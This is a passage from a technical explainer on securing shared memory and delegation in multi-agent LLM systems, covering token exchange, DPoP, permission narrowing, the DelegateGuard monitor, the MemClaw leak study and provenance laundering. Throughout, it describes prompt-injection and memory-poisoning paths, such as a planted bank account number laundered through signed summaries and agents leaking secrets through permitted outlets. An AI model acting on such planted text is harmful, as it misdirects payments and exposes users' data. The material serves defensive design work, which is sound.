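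The actor token is optional. Without it, the server can issue only an impersonation token, which makes the sub-agent indistinguishable from the consultant. A store that accepts such tokens is again assuming that every caller is the owner, even though the tokens are properly signed.

The record of earlier actors also has limited use for security, because the standard requires whoever receives the token to base access decisions only on its main fields and the current actor. The consultant's store could log that a web-browsing agent had handled the job earlier, but the standard wouldn't let it refuse the request for that reason. Any narrowing of access has to happen when the server issues the token, and the standard leaves this to the server's own policy. It also doesn't require that cancelling the first token cancels the tokens that programs obtained with it.

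Two Internet-Drafts try to fill these gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check a chain of actors across several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the actors and classify each one by kind of entity. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire unless their authors renew them, and Prasad and colleagues issued another version of theirs in June 2026, so a developer shouldn't yet count on other companies' products to support either proposal.

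*SentinelAgent* (2026) shows what a verifiable chain can look like. Each signed token includes a hash of the one before it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the earlier token. For a chain of tokens τ₀, τ₁, … τₙ, three conditions must hold:

- The sender of τ₀ is a human user.
- The recipient of τᵢ is the sender of τᵢ₊₁.
- The hash inside τᵢ equals H(τᵢ₋₁), for every i above 0.

If a sub-agent tried to cut the orchestrator out of the record, the second and third conditions would fail.

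### Tying a token to a key

Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, which is a particular problem for shared memories because they sometimes hold credentials. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023, RFC 9449) ties each token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software keeps the private key and uses it to sign a new proof for every request. The store checks the signature against the public key linked to the token. An agent that finds the billing agent's token in an old note can't use it without the private key.

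The proof covers the type of request, the web address without its query, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token, but not the body of the request. If the store receives all its searches at one address, the billing agent's software can sign a valid proof for a search about banner quotes or about every supplier's bank account. Silverlock solves this by having the software around the model finalise the complete request, check it against the task, and send exactly that version.

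DPoP protects against theft, so it doesn't help with a confused deputy. In the invoice case, nobody stole anything, and the finance sub-agent would sign the request with its own key. Gallo argues more generally that tying a token to a key establishes who may use it, but not whether a particular use continues the job that led to it.

### Narrowing permissions at each handover

Gallo's rule is that permissions may only stay the same or shrink when work passes from one agent to another. If Cᵢ is the set of permissions at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ at every step. So no later agent in the chain can have a permission that was missing at the start (Cₙ ⊆ C₀) or dropped at an earlier step.

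Silverlock calculates the starting set by intersection, which means keeping only the permissions that appear on every list. The lists are the task template, the permissions of the person who starts the task and those of the agent service, and the result is then subject to any further rules from whoever owns the data. For the trade-fair job:

orchestrator's permissions = owner's permissions ∩ orchestrator's limit ∩ task template

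sub-agent's permissions = orchestrator's permissions ∩ sub-agent's limit ∩ subtask request

To keep the table readable, assume that the sub-agent's own limit allows everything in the subtask request.

| Permission | Owner | Orchestrator's limit | Task template | Orchestrator gets | Subtask request | Sub-agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read trade-fair notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | **Yes** |
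| Read old quotes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | No | **No** |
| Read supplier bank details | Yes | No | Yes | **No** | Yes | **No** |
| Read client contracts | Yes | Yes | No | **No** | No | **No** |
| Write notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | **Yes** |
| Browse the web | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | **Yes** |
| Send payments | Yes | No | No | **No** | No | **No** |

Two mistakes in this example do no harm. Whoever wrote the template allowed access to all supplier records, including bank details, but the orchestrator's own limit excludes bank details. The subtask request then includes them again, perhaps because of text on a web page, but the orchestrator can't pass on a permission it doesn't have. When the orchestrator searches for "Norwood Print", it now gets the old banner quotes without the account number.

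The orchestrator needs the permission in the web-browsing row so that it can pass it on, even though it never opens a web page itself. Gallo allows for this by letting a permission cover what a principal may cause to happen as well as what it does directly.

Developers can apply the rule with macaroons, a kind of token introduced in 2014. Any holder of a macaroon can add a restriction, such as a time limit or a permitted recipient, but nobody can remove one. The orchestrator could therefore narrow its own token before passing it to the sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues add that the service receiving the token must be able to interpret the restriction.

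The billing agent is a harder case because it has a standing permission to send payments every night. Suppose the orchestrator asks it, in the middle of the trade-fair job, to pay a deposit on a banner. Like Hardy's compiler, the billing agent has two sources of authority. If it uses its nightly permission, the payment goes through even though the trade-fair job never included payments. The payment service would refuse if it checked the permissions that came with the orchestrator's request, and Gallo's model requires this check. But the model is mathematical and assumes that the evidence linking one step to the next can't be forged, and producing such evidence is a separate engineering problem.

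None of this makes an entry true. The research sub-agent is allowed to write notes, so it can still save the wrong account number for Norwood Print. The billing agent may then find that number, because it is allowed to read supplier account numbers.

### DelegateGuard's tests

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that enforces this kind of narrowing outside the model. It checks every tool call, message between agents, memory write and handover. Each grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data the holder may carry, the operations it may perform, the outlets it may send data to, and how many more handovers the grant allows. The monitor permits an action only if the holder, purpose, data, operation and outlet all match the grant and nobody has revoked that grant or any grant above it in the chain.

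The researchers tested it on five kinds of office work: sorting email, scheduling, summarising contracts, reviewing code and following up with customers. Attacks arrived through tool results, shared memory or messages from other agents. In the first test, the monitor blocked all 45 forbidden actions and allowed all 45 legitimate ones. The researchers acknowledge that this mainly confirms that the program follows its own rules.

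The tests with real models are more informative. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases respectively, and the monitor blocked every proposal. In a further test, Qwen agents held longer conversations and could try again after a refusal. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks with the monitor in place.

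All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent is meant to post a comment that outsiders can read. The 45 runs included nine of each of the five kinds of work, so every attacked code-review run leaked. The overall leak rate of 20% therefore reflects the mix of tasks more than how often the monitor fails. If two of the five tasks had ended in a public comment, the rate would presumably have been nearer 40%.

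In a further test of 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's permissions, DelegateGuard and a simple list of permitted outlets let the same three through. DelegateGuard also refused ten other cases that the list allowed. In five of them, a worker carried on after the user had cancelled the job, and in the other five, an agent tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted outlet. A filter that searched the output for secret text stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate actions.

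Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can close the remaining gap. The proof assumes a monitor that bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, outlet and chain of grants, and doesn't examine the content or the amount of data. If the monitor permits an action that sends harmless content through an outlet outsiders can observe, it also permits the action when a secret replaces that content and everything else stays the same, because its inputs haven't changed. An outsider can then read the secret.

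The consultant's orchestrator could run into this problem while doing its job properly. If it has permission to email Norwood Print for a quote, a hidden instruction might get it to include another client's budget in the message. Removing its permission to send email would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent the orchestrator from requesting the quote. The researchers recommend checking the content, or requiring an explicit decision to release the data, at any outlet that outsiders can see.

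The monitor also depends on a correct first grant. When the researchers added a single external outlet for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor hadn't changed. A consultant who ticks "allow all" during set-up would get much the same result.

### What frameworks and standards provide

Dantuluri and Sundi asked in August 2026 how much of this protection developers get by default. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, then considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injection that obtains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. From these they derived eight requirements:

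- a chain of delegation that leads back to a person
- permissions that only narrow at each handover
- tokens tied to their holder
- short-lived credentials
- automatic replacement of keys
- revocation that reaches every checkpoint promptly
- a tamper-evident log
- access decisions made outside the model

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, met none of the eight by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran the attacks on LangGraph with a scripted agent, and judged the other two by inspecting their code. They note that none of the three claims to be an authorisation system, so the frameworks leave authorisation to the developer. They also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which covered LangGraph and some other frameworks and likewise found that none rechecked each tool call by default.

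The Model Context Protocol did better. Its authorisation specification of 28 July 2026 builds on OAuth, and Dantuluri and Sundi credit it with using short-lived tokens and checking them outside the client's model. The specification also requires each token to be valid for only one server, so a token for the consultant's memory server wouldn't work at her bank. But it doesn't narrow permissions at each handover or record how one agent delegated to another. Silverlock adds that the specification sets no rules for individual tools or for the details of a request. The developer has to make sure that a token for reading old quotes doesn't also give access to the bank details.

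Dantuluri and Sundi judged the protocol by reading its specification, and two of their tables are inconsistent about how far the protocol covers key replacement, revocation and logging. Anyone choosing a product based on those features should check the specification.

They also compared nine identity and delegation standards and found that none met all eight requirements. Token exchange records the delegation chain, DPoP ties a token to its holder, and macaroons narrow permissions, but no standard combines these functions for agents that delegate to one another. None of the nine comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *SentinelAgent* attaches controls from NIST's general security catalogue, 800-53, to each delegation token, and Dantuluri and Sundi cite NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) as background. Neither publication defines a format for an agent's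 identity or for a delegation chain.

To show that the pieces can work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. In a simulation, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 possible actions with a shared token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision, which is too short a delay to justify leaving such a check out.

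These results deserve some caution. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, and they designed the broker to meet their own list of requirements. They haven't yet connected it to the frameworks they criticise or tested it with a live model. A stolen token still worked when the attacker could pass as the program that owned it, so the design depends on verifying workload identity properly. Mellafe Zuvic's audit partly confirms the finding about the frameworks, so that finding is better supported than the case for the broker.

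### Cloudflare's proposal

Silverlock's Agent Access Model is a vendor's proposal for assembling these parts. An identity broker issues the task credential. An access engine compares every action with the task's permissions, and a separate control, the Trust Ratchet, removes some of those permissions after the agent reads protected data. The software that runs the agent's tools and the network the agent uses both enforce the permissions, so if a bug lets a forbidden tool call through, the network may still block the connection.

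A log records what each task did and on whose behalf, based on data from the enforcement points rather than the model's own account. A review process uses this log to suggest changes to the templates. For example, if the trade-fair job never needs old quotes, the consultant might remove access to them from future runs. Silverlock warns against widening a template just because an agent is repeatedly refused the same request, since an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

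Cloudflare sells the kind of network and computing services these controls would run on, so it has a commercial interest in the design. Silverlock presents the model as a reference architecture rather than a detailed technical specification. The model depends on agents being unable to bypass the checkpoints, which is easier to arrange on a company network than on a consultant's laptop.

Silverlock also separates the controls available today for an agent working on behalf of one person from the harder problem of an agent that several people share. The consultant has the easier problem, because every chain of delegation in her business starts with her. In a research group with a shared agent, one job may combine requests from two colleagues with different permissions. Limiting the agent to the permissions they share would be safe, but it might then be unable to read files that one of them needs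 for her part of the work.

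## Deciding what each caller may read

When the orchestrator searches for "Norwood Print" during the trade-fair job, the store can now identify which program is asking, for whom and for what job. The search has to use that information, but similarity scoring doesn't. *Securing the Agent* (2026) calls this the "relevance-authorization gap". In its tests of a service shared by separate customers, or tenants, searches without a permission check returned another tenant's data in 98–100% of attempts.

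Permission has to be a yes-or-no test, separate from the score. If a developer only lowers the scores of forbidden entries, the store can still return them. For the query "Where do I pay Norwood Print?", halving the account number's score from 0.96 to 0.48 still leaves it ahead of the train seat entry at 0.28, so the store returns the account number whenever it holds nothing better. Measuring agents' task success won't reveal that the test is missing. In *MAP-Graph*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed their permission filter, and task success rose from 94.96% to 96.00% while every observed unauthorised read succeeded.

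### Filter first, then rank

A store that applies the test properly handles a query in this order:

1. It establishes who is calling, for whom and for which job.
2. It removes every entry whose scope (the set of callers allowed to see it) excludes this caller.
3. It ranks the remaining entries by relevance and returns the best ones.

Many systems rank entries first and then filter out those the caller may not read, which can leave the caller with too few. Suppose the store returns at most ten entries, and eight of the ten best matches for "Norwood Print" are bank details and client contracts that the orchestrator may not read. The orchestrator gets the other two entries but not the banner quote in eleventh place, which it is allowed to read.

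Filtering late can also expose unauthorised material. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of systems that fetch stored text for a model, cites a study by Namboothiri in which late filtering did so in 86.1% of queries. It also cites two studies in which filtering inside the database eliminated leaks between tenants.

But late filtering doesn't always leak. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) tested a version that ranked the best 20 entries and dropped the forbidden ones before passing the rest to the model. No forbidden entry reached the model, and the version found as much useful material as filtering first. Whether late filtering leaks probably depends on what processes the results before the filter runs. Namboothiri argues that the permission check must come before any learned component, such as a model that re-orders search results. Liu's version had no such component,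 and the eight competing entries in the test never filled the 20 places, whereas filtering first works without either condition.

The filter should also be ordinary code. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that the AI-driven filter in a system called ARBITER scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls as false alarms or misses increase. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

### The read condition

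Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, state the requirement formally. For a caller a, a result r, and an entry w with scope s under the store's rules G:

w ∈ r ⇒ auth(a, s, G)

An entry may appear in a result only if the caller has permission for the entry's full scope. Scopes are often nested. An agent belongs to a fleet, which is a group of agents, and the fleet belongs to a tenant. A caller must not see an entry meant only for another fleet, even if both fleets belong to the same tenant.

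The condition applies to every way of reading the data, including searching, fetching an entry by its identifier, listing the whole store, following links between entries and reading a summary. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks permission again at each link. Without this check, a caller could start from an entry it may read and follow links to one it may not read.

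In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) checked every read route in a personal agent with three kinds of memory. When a caller looked up a name directly, the system gave the same "not found" reply whether the entry was missing or forbidden, so the caller couldn't learn that a forbidden entry existed. Summaries were harder because some combined facts from several conversations without recording where each fact came from, so no check could separate the permitted facts from the others. The system withheld those summaries from everyone except the owner.

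When a caller may read only part of what it asked for, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) gives the store three options: refuse, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the caller to narrow the request. The explanation reveals that something is hidden, which conflicts with the uniform "not found" reply. The right choice depends on the caller. The research sub-agent reads strangers' web pages and need not be told that bank details exist. But the billing agent needs to be told when a result is incomplete, or it may pay an invoice without seeing the credit note that reduces it.

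### The MemClaw study

Margalit and colleagues tested the read condition on MemClaw, a commercial memory service. Three of the five researchers work for Caura.ai, the company behind the service, and the team also wrote the test software, so this is not an independent audit, though they report the product's failures prominently.

A MemClaw entry may be visible to one agent, to a fleet or to the whole tenant. Each agent also has a trust level:

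| Trust level | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reading only |
| 1 | Writing within the agent's own fleet |
| 2 | Reading other fleets' entries |
| 3 | Writing to other fleets |

The researchers set up four fleets of six agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself. The researchers then tried to reach each of the eight secrets on behalf of each of the 24 agents, for a total of 192 probes. Of these, 28 should have succeeded: 24 in which an agent read its fleet's shared secret and four in which an agent read its own. The other 164 should have failed if the fleet and agent boundaries applied.

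All 164 probes that fetched the secrets by identifier succeeded. The test software used a tenant-wide key, which in MemClaw is meant to give access to everything in the tenant, so this isn't a violation in itself. But it does show that if every agent holds such a key, scopes inside a tenant don't protect memories from being fetched by identifier.

To test the boundary, the researchers created two keys, each tied to a different agent in the same fleet, one with trust level 1 and the other with level 2. The level 1 agent was not allowed to read other fleets' entries, but it fetched one by its identifier. MemClaw had identified the agent correctly and discarded any agent name that the client supplied. But the handler, the code that answers fetch requests, checked only the tenant and ignored the agent's fleet, the agent's trust level and the entry's scope.

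The service's operators fixed the handler the next day. In a new test of 96 fetches, level 1 agents failed in all 36 attempts to read another fleet's entry, and level 2 agents succeeded in all 36 of theirs. The 95% confidence interval for the level 1 success rate runs up to 9.6%, though a fixed rule in code is less likely than a model to fail at random. Nobody can now reproduce the original flaw on the live service, so the evidence for it is a dated observation and the researchers' reading of the code.

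Separately, the fleet filter on searches let through entries it should have excluded. Each search asked for entries from the probing agent's own fleet, but 72 of the 164 probes that should have failed (43.9%) still returned the secret. Four of the 28 legitimate probes failed to return theirs. These searches also used the tenant-wide key, so they don't prove that an agent with its own key could have retrieved the secrets.

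Another part of the study seems to contradict this. In a test of how entries spread, one agent wrote 40 entries for its fleet. Agents in the same fleet found them in 117 of 120 probes, and agents from other fleets found them in 0 of 80. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the cross-fleet result here and the leak test, since the 95% intervals are 0–4.6% and 36.5–51.6%, respectively.

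The totals in the leak test suggest that search may have shown the fleet secrets to everyone and the private secrets to nobody, including the agents that wrote them. Each of the four fleet secrets had 18 agents outside its fleet, and 4 × 18 is 72. Four agents had private secrets, the same as the number of missed reads. This inference rests only on the arithmetic, and it makes the 0 of 80 harder to explain, because those entries were also meant for one fleet. The second test may have missed some leaks, because each search could return at most 20 of its 40 entries, and outsiders searched only once, while agents in the same fleet could keep trying for 30 seconds. The retest after the fix covered only fetches by identifier, so a buyer should treat the search leak as unresolved.

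The study also tested how MemClaw handles history and contradictions. MemClaw correctly traced all 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before, back to their writers. When two contradictory entries both reached the store, it marked the older one as outdated in 90 of 90 cases. But a check for near-duplicates rejected 206 of 400 writes before they reached the contradiction detector, partly because the test's wording was repetitive. This could affect the consultant, because if Norwood Print changes banks, the sentence with the new account number will be almost identical to the old one, and the store may reject the correction.

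### Private and shared tiers

MemClaw's scopes mostly follow how a company groups its agents. Collaborative Memory, the system that Rezazadeh and colleagues built at Accenture, instead bases access on how each entry was created. Every entry has a permanent record of its creation time, the user, the agents that helped create it and the resources they used, such as a database or a folder.

The store has two tiers. A user's private tier holds entries from that user's own work, which nobody else can read. The shared tier holds entries that other users may read if they pass a test. Let A(m) be the agents that contributed to entry m, and R(m) the resources they used. Agent a, working for user u at time t, may read m only if:

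A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

A(u, t) is the set of agents the user may currently use, and R(a, t) is the set of resources the agent may currently use.

Suppose the consultant hires an assistant, and the shared tier contains a note that the research sub-agent wrote using a folder of client contracts. The assistant is allowed to use the research sub-agent, so the note passes the first half of the test. But if the agent now serving him can't open the contracts folder, it can't read the note either. The rule uses current permissions, so if the consultant later revokes an agent's access to the folder, that agent also loses access to shared notes based on it.

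Separate policies control reading and writing. A write policy determines what goes into each tier. For example, the system could keep a client's name in the private version of a note and remove it from the shared one. A read policy determines how much of the permitted material the agent receives and whether it is edited first. In the experiments, a model edited entries before storage, and agents received the permitted entries word for word.

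Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three experiments:

- **Everyone may read everything.** Five users asked questions about news articles through six specialist agents. When half of the questions overlapped between users, shared memory reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Accuracy averaged above 90%.
- **Different roles have different access.** Four business roles worked through 200 invented project queries. Sharing again reduced the number of calls, but the questions had no reference answers, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy.
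- **Permissions change over time.** Five users asked science questions while the researchers added permissions and then removed them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they had permission to use at the time.

The saving of up to 61% comes from the experiment with no restrictions, so it measures the value of sharing but not safety. The third experiment is the best evidence that the permissions work, but nobody in it tried to get around them. Rezazadeh and colleagues also warn that models can occasionally breach a policy. This applies directly to the write policy, because if a model fails to remove a client's name, the name ends up in the shared tier.

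### Permissions of the audience

Each of these checks concerns the program that reads the entry, but other people may see the program's answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel and gives it her access. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's pay budget, the agent reads the salary files, as it is entitled to, and posts an answer that shows everyone in the channel the chief executive's salary.

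Kolhe's remedy is to identify, before the search begins, everyone who will see the answer, and to retrieve only what all of them may read. Kolhe works on AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, and supports the case with four serious security flaws from 2025. These are weaker evidence than the Slack example because in three of them the data went to an attacker's server, which wouldn't appear on a list of channel members, and the fourth involved impersonating a user.

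Liu applies a similar idea to memory, using who was present when the agent learned something. Each entry m has an audience, Aud(m), made up of the people and agents in that conversation. If V is the set of people and agents present now, the store may use the entry only when V ⊆ Aud(m). So everyone present now must have been in the original audience. Here is the rule applied to three of the consultant's entries:

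| Entry | Original audience | She is alone | She is with the client | She is with the client and Norwood Print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the trade fair | Consultant, client, Norwood Print | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The client's budget | Consultant, client | Yes | Yes | No |
| Norwood Print's account number | Consultant, Norwood Print | Yes | No | No |

If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public entries. Planted text can't widen its own audience, but it can still mislead the people already in it.

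The later paper extends the rule to summaries and exceptions. A summary that combines several entries can be read only by people who may read all of them, so only the consultant and the client may read one that covers the fair's dates and the client's budget. The owner can also show an entry to a named group, but that permission doesn't extend to summaries made from it. The rule tends to block too much rather than too little. For example, if the consultant tells two clients the same fact in separate conversations, the agent won't mention it when both are present.

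Liu tested the extended rule on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. Recall@5 is the share of permitted, relevant entries that appear among the first five results.

| Method | Contexts containing a forbidden entry | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 82% | 0.674 |
| A separate memory for each session | 0% | 0.740 |
| Rank 20 entries, then filter by audience | 0% | 0.972 |
| Filter by audience, then rank | 0% | 0.972 |

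The zeros are unsurprising, because the code excludes forbidden entries by design. Permission checks also improved recall, which is a more useful finding. Without them, entries about other people displaced relevant, permitted ones. On one type of question, recall fell from 0.974 to 0.616 as Liu added eight entries about other people, but it didn't fall with the audience filter.

The model rarely answered about the wrong person, even when its context was full of forbidden entries. It did so in 7 of 9,984 answers without a filter and in none with one, a difference too small to show whether filtering improves answers. The evidence also comes from a single independent researcher, who used one answering model, invented conversations and a keyword search. A real deployment has to match email addresses and phone numbers to people, and any mistake in that matching will carry over into the rule's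 decisions.

The audience rule could also help stop the consultant's orchestrator from putting a client's budget in an email to Norwood Print, because the store would treat the printer as part of the audience and withhold the budget. This works only if the orchestrator starts the email with a fresh context. If it still has the budget in context from an earlier part of the job, filtering the next search won't remove it.

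### Separate stores or one filtered store

The consultant could avoid most of this filtering by giving each caller its own store. The orchestrator couldn't read bank details, for example, if its store didn't contain them. But separate stores prevent useful sharing, as the recall of 0.740 for separate session memories shows. In the Accenture experiment, agents with separate memories also had to look up again what another user's agent had already found. Any entry that several callers need must be copied into each of their stores, and if Norwood Print's address changes, somebody has to correct every copy.

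In large systems, the choice also affects speed and storage. A big vector store doesn't compare a query with every entry. It uses an index that links similar vectors, so the search can move quickly towards the closest ones. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how much extra searching a shared index requires:

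λ = entries in the index / entries in the index that the caller may read, rounded up

If the index holds 10,000 entries and the caller may read 500 of them, the search has to consider about 20 times as many candidates to find the same number of permitted results. A separate index for each role avoids this, but an entry that five roles share is then stored five times. *HONEYBEE* (2025) found that a separate index for each user or combination of roles could take more than 50 times the storage but make queries less than twice as fast.

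Han and colleagues propose a compromise that groups entries by who may read them and copies some groups to speed up search, up to a storage limit. They also found that one shared index is more efficient when a caller may read most of the data.

| | Separate stores | One filtered store |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Duplicate entries and repeated work | Extra searching, and a permission check on every route |
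| How it fails | A caller misses something it may read, or uses an outdated copy | A route without the check exposes entries to the wrong caller |
| Worst mistake | Connecting a caller to the wrong store, which exposes everything in it | Giving every caller a key that bypasses the filter |

The failures also differ in how easily people notice them. An agent that can't find a supplier's address does poor work, and somebody usually complains. An agent that can read too much may do better work, as the agents did when Wang and colleagues removed their filter, so nobody has a reason to look for the fault. The researchers found MemClaw's faulty handler by trying to read entries that should have been inaccessible to them.

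The consultant's store is too small for search speed to matter. Han and colleagues found that on small collections, comparing the query with every entry is faster than using an index, so her store can remove the forbidden entries and compare the query with all the rest. Keeping most of her notes in one filtered store makes sense, because her programs work on the same clients and suppliers. Few callers need bank details and passwords, though, and a leak would be expensive, so she could keep those in a second store that only she and the billing agent can open, each with their own credential. A missing check in the main store then couldn't expose the account number to the orchestrator, and she would still have only one copy to update.

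## Recording where written-back data came from

A read filter can't help the billing agent choose between the two account numbers for Norwood Print, since the agent is allowed to read both. The store has to record where each entry came from (its provenance) when it saves the entry, so that the agent can distinguish the number in the supplier's letter from the one on a stranger's website. This record also has to be preserved when agents copy, shorten and combine entries. Margalit and colleagues call its loss "provenance collapse". A caller can still retrieve the fact, but nobody can find out who wrote it, when, or from which source.

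### Fields of a written-back entry

The table shows the provenance fields for the note in which the research sub-agent saved the wrong account number.

| Field | What it records | Value for this note |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The person or program that wrote the entry | Research sub-agent |
| Principal acted for | The person the writer was working for, and on which job | The consultant, trade-fair job |
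| Channel | How the content reached the writer | Web page |
| Time | When the store saved the entry | 14 May, 11:20 |
| Parents | The earlier entries and outside sources the writer used | A saved copy of the web page |
| Scope | Which callers may read the entry | All four callers |
| Trust label | How far the store trusts the channel | Untrusted |
| Signature | Evidence of who wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it | Made with the sub-agent's key |

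Published designs tend to cover only some of these fields. Wang and colleagues' MAP-Graph records the agent that owns an entry, who may see it, references to its sources and parents, and an optional trust label. Ouyang and Hou's *MemLineage* (2026) adds a signature and two hashes, one of the original data and one of the model's context when it wrote the entry. An investigator who still has a copy of the web page could use the first hash to check that it is the page the agent read. MemLineage's format has no field for scope or for the person the writer was working for, though a store can take that person's identity from the task credential.

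Official advice is less specific. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), the software-security organisation OWASP already advises agent developers to attach provenance to every memory write.

These fields, like the caller's identity, shouldn't come from the model. The store's server can get the writer and the job from the caller's credential and the time from its own clock. The software around the model can track which tool returned a piece of text and which entries it put in the context, so it can supply the channel and the parents.

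### The label ceiling

Trust labels need at least three levels, which can be called untrusted, agent and trusted, from lowest to highest. Text from web pages or incoming email is untrusted, an agent's own observations get the agent label, and anything the consultant types is trusted.

Some systems let a caller propose a label for what it writes. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes one, the memory software Aegis, which doesn't let a caller declare a trust label higher than its own.

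declared label ≤ caller's own label

Under this ceiling, the research sub-agent can label its note no higher than "agent". Without it, the sub-agent could follow an instruction on a web page to save the note as "trusted", and the store would accept the label. Callers may still choose a lower label. For example, the consultant might dictate a rumour about a supplier's finances and mark it as "untrusted".

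The ceiling alone doesn't protect the billing agent, because the sub-agent could still copy a number from a website and give it the agent label. *ClawMMU* (2026) closes this gap by giving derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs. Combining the two rules gives:

label of new entry = lowest of (declared label, caller's own label, labels of all parents)

The sub-agent's note has an untrusted web page as a parent, so it stays untrusted whatever the sub-agent declares.

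Labelling an entry trusted or untrusted doesn't establish whether it is true, as Karunanidhi, who develops Aegis, points out. But the store can assign a label without any information about whether the entry is true, while a content filter sometimes needs that information. In one of Karunanidhi's tests, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and a planted entry gave the number as 15. Aegis's four-stage content filter rejected none of 360 planted entries of this kind, because they read like ordinary conversation. To catch the error, a filter would need the correct number of playlists.

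### Why a derived entry takes the intersection of its parents' scopes

A summary can reveal anything in the entries it draws on. Suppose the orchestrator is preparing a client's stand and writes a summary from these two entries:

| Entry | Consultant | Orchestrator | Research sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-fair notes | May read | May read | May read |
| Client's budget | May read | May read | May not read |
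| Summary of both | May read | May read | **May not read** |

If the summary took the scope of the trade-fair notes, the research sub-agent could learn the budget from it. As in Liu's audience rule, only callers who may read every parent should be able to read the summary. For parents p₁ to pₙ:

scope of summary = scope(p₁) ∩ scope(p₂) ∩ … ∩ scope(pₙ)

*ClawMMU* has the same rule. The equivalent test in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse company databases, is whether the person asking for a result could have produced it themselves. Recording the information needed for this test took four to eight times the storage but added at most 13.8 microseconds to a retrieval.

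If the store enforced its read rules, the writer must have been able to read each parent, so the intersection never excludes the writer. But it can exclude callers who would do no harm. The research sub-agent, for example, could not read a summary that used the client's entry only for the date of a meeting. The consultant could check the summary and release a copy, or the orchestrator could write two summaries, one from each entry.

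Scope and trust need separate fields because a parent can affect one without affecting the other. A public web page lowers the summary's trust label without narrowing its scope, since anyone may read the page. If the consultant typed in the client's budget herself, the budget narrows the summary's scope but doesn't lower its trust label.

### A false account number with a valid signature

Now suppose that the store checks signatures but doesn't record parents. Here is what happens to the number from the stranger's website:

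| Step | Text | Signed by | Is the signature valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | "Norwood Printing: please pay account 55028164" | Nobody | There is none |
| Sub-agent's note | "Norwood Print takes payment to account 55028164" | Research sub-agent | Yes |
| Orchestrator's summary | "Norwood Print: banners, two-week lead time, account 55028164" | Orchestrator | Yes |

At 2 a.m. the billing agent finds the summary. It has a valid signature from the orchestrator, which is one of the consultant's own programs, and it no longer mentions the website the number came from. The number now appears to come from a trusted source, although neither program did anything unusual.

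A valid signature proves that whoever holds the writer's private key signed exactly this text. The orchestrator signed the summary, so the check correctly passes. It would also pass if the number had come from the supplier's letter, a website or a model hallucination. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) adds that an attacker who takes over an authorised writer, such as a plugin, can produce false entries with valid signatures.

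Ouyang and Hou tested this weakness across two sessions. In the first, an agent read an outside supplier's document and saved a summary under the user's own key. In the second, it retrieved only the summary. A store that checked signatures treated the summary as trusted and let the agent send an email that the document had prompted.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the loss of provenance from laundering. Provenance is lost when the store no longer has a record of where a claim came from. Laundering happens when the claim then appears to have more authority than its source justifies. The wording may stay the same throughout, so checking the wording later can't recover the source.

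Laundering can be almost universal even when few attacks succeed, so a developer who counts only successful attacks could think an affected memory is fairly safe. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) measured both on AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests for agents that use tools. With a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the attack succeeded only 8.3% of the time after the memory had condensed its records, but the laundering rate was 99.0%.

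The same experiments tested partial remedies. Filtering by provenance failed when it was done after an ordinary summary. Readable notes about the source in the memory text didn't stop harmful actions unless a separate check enforced them. A check without reliable provenance blocked the attacks, but it also blocked legitimate actions that the user had confirmed.

### How MemLineage carries a label forward

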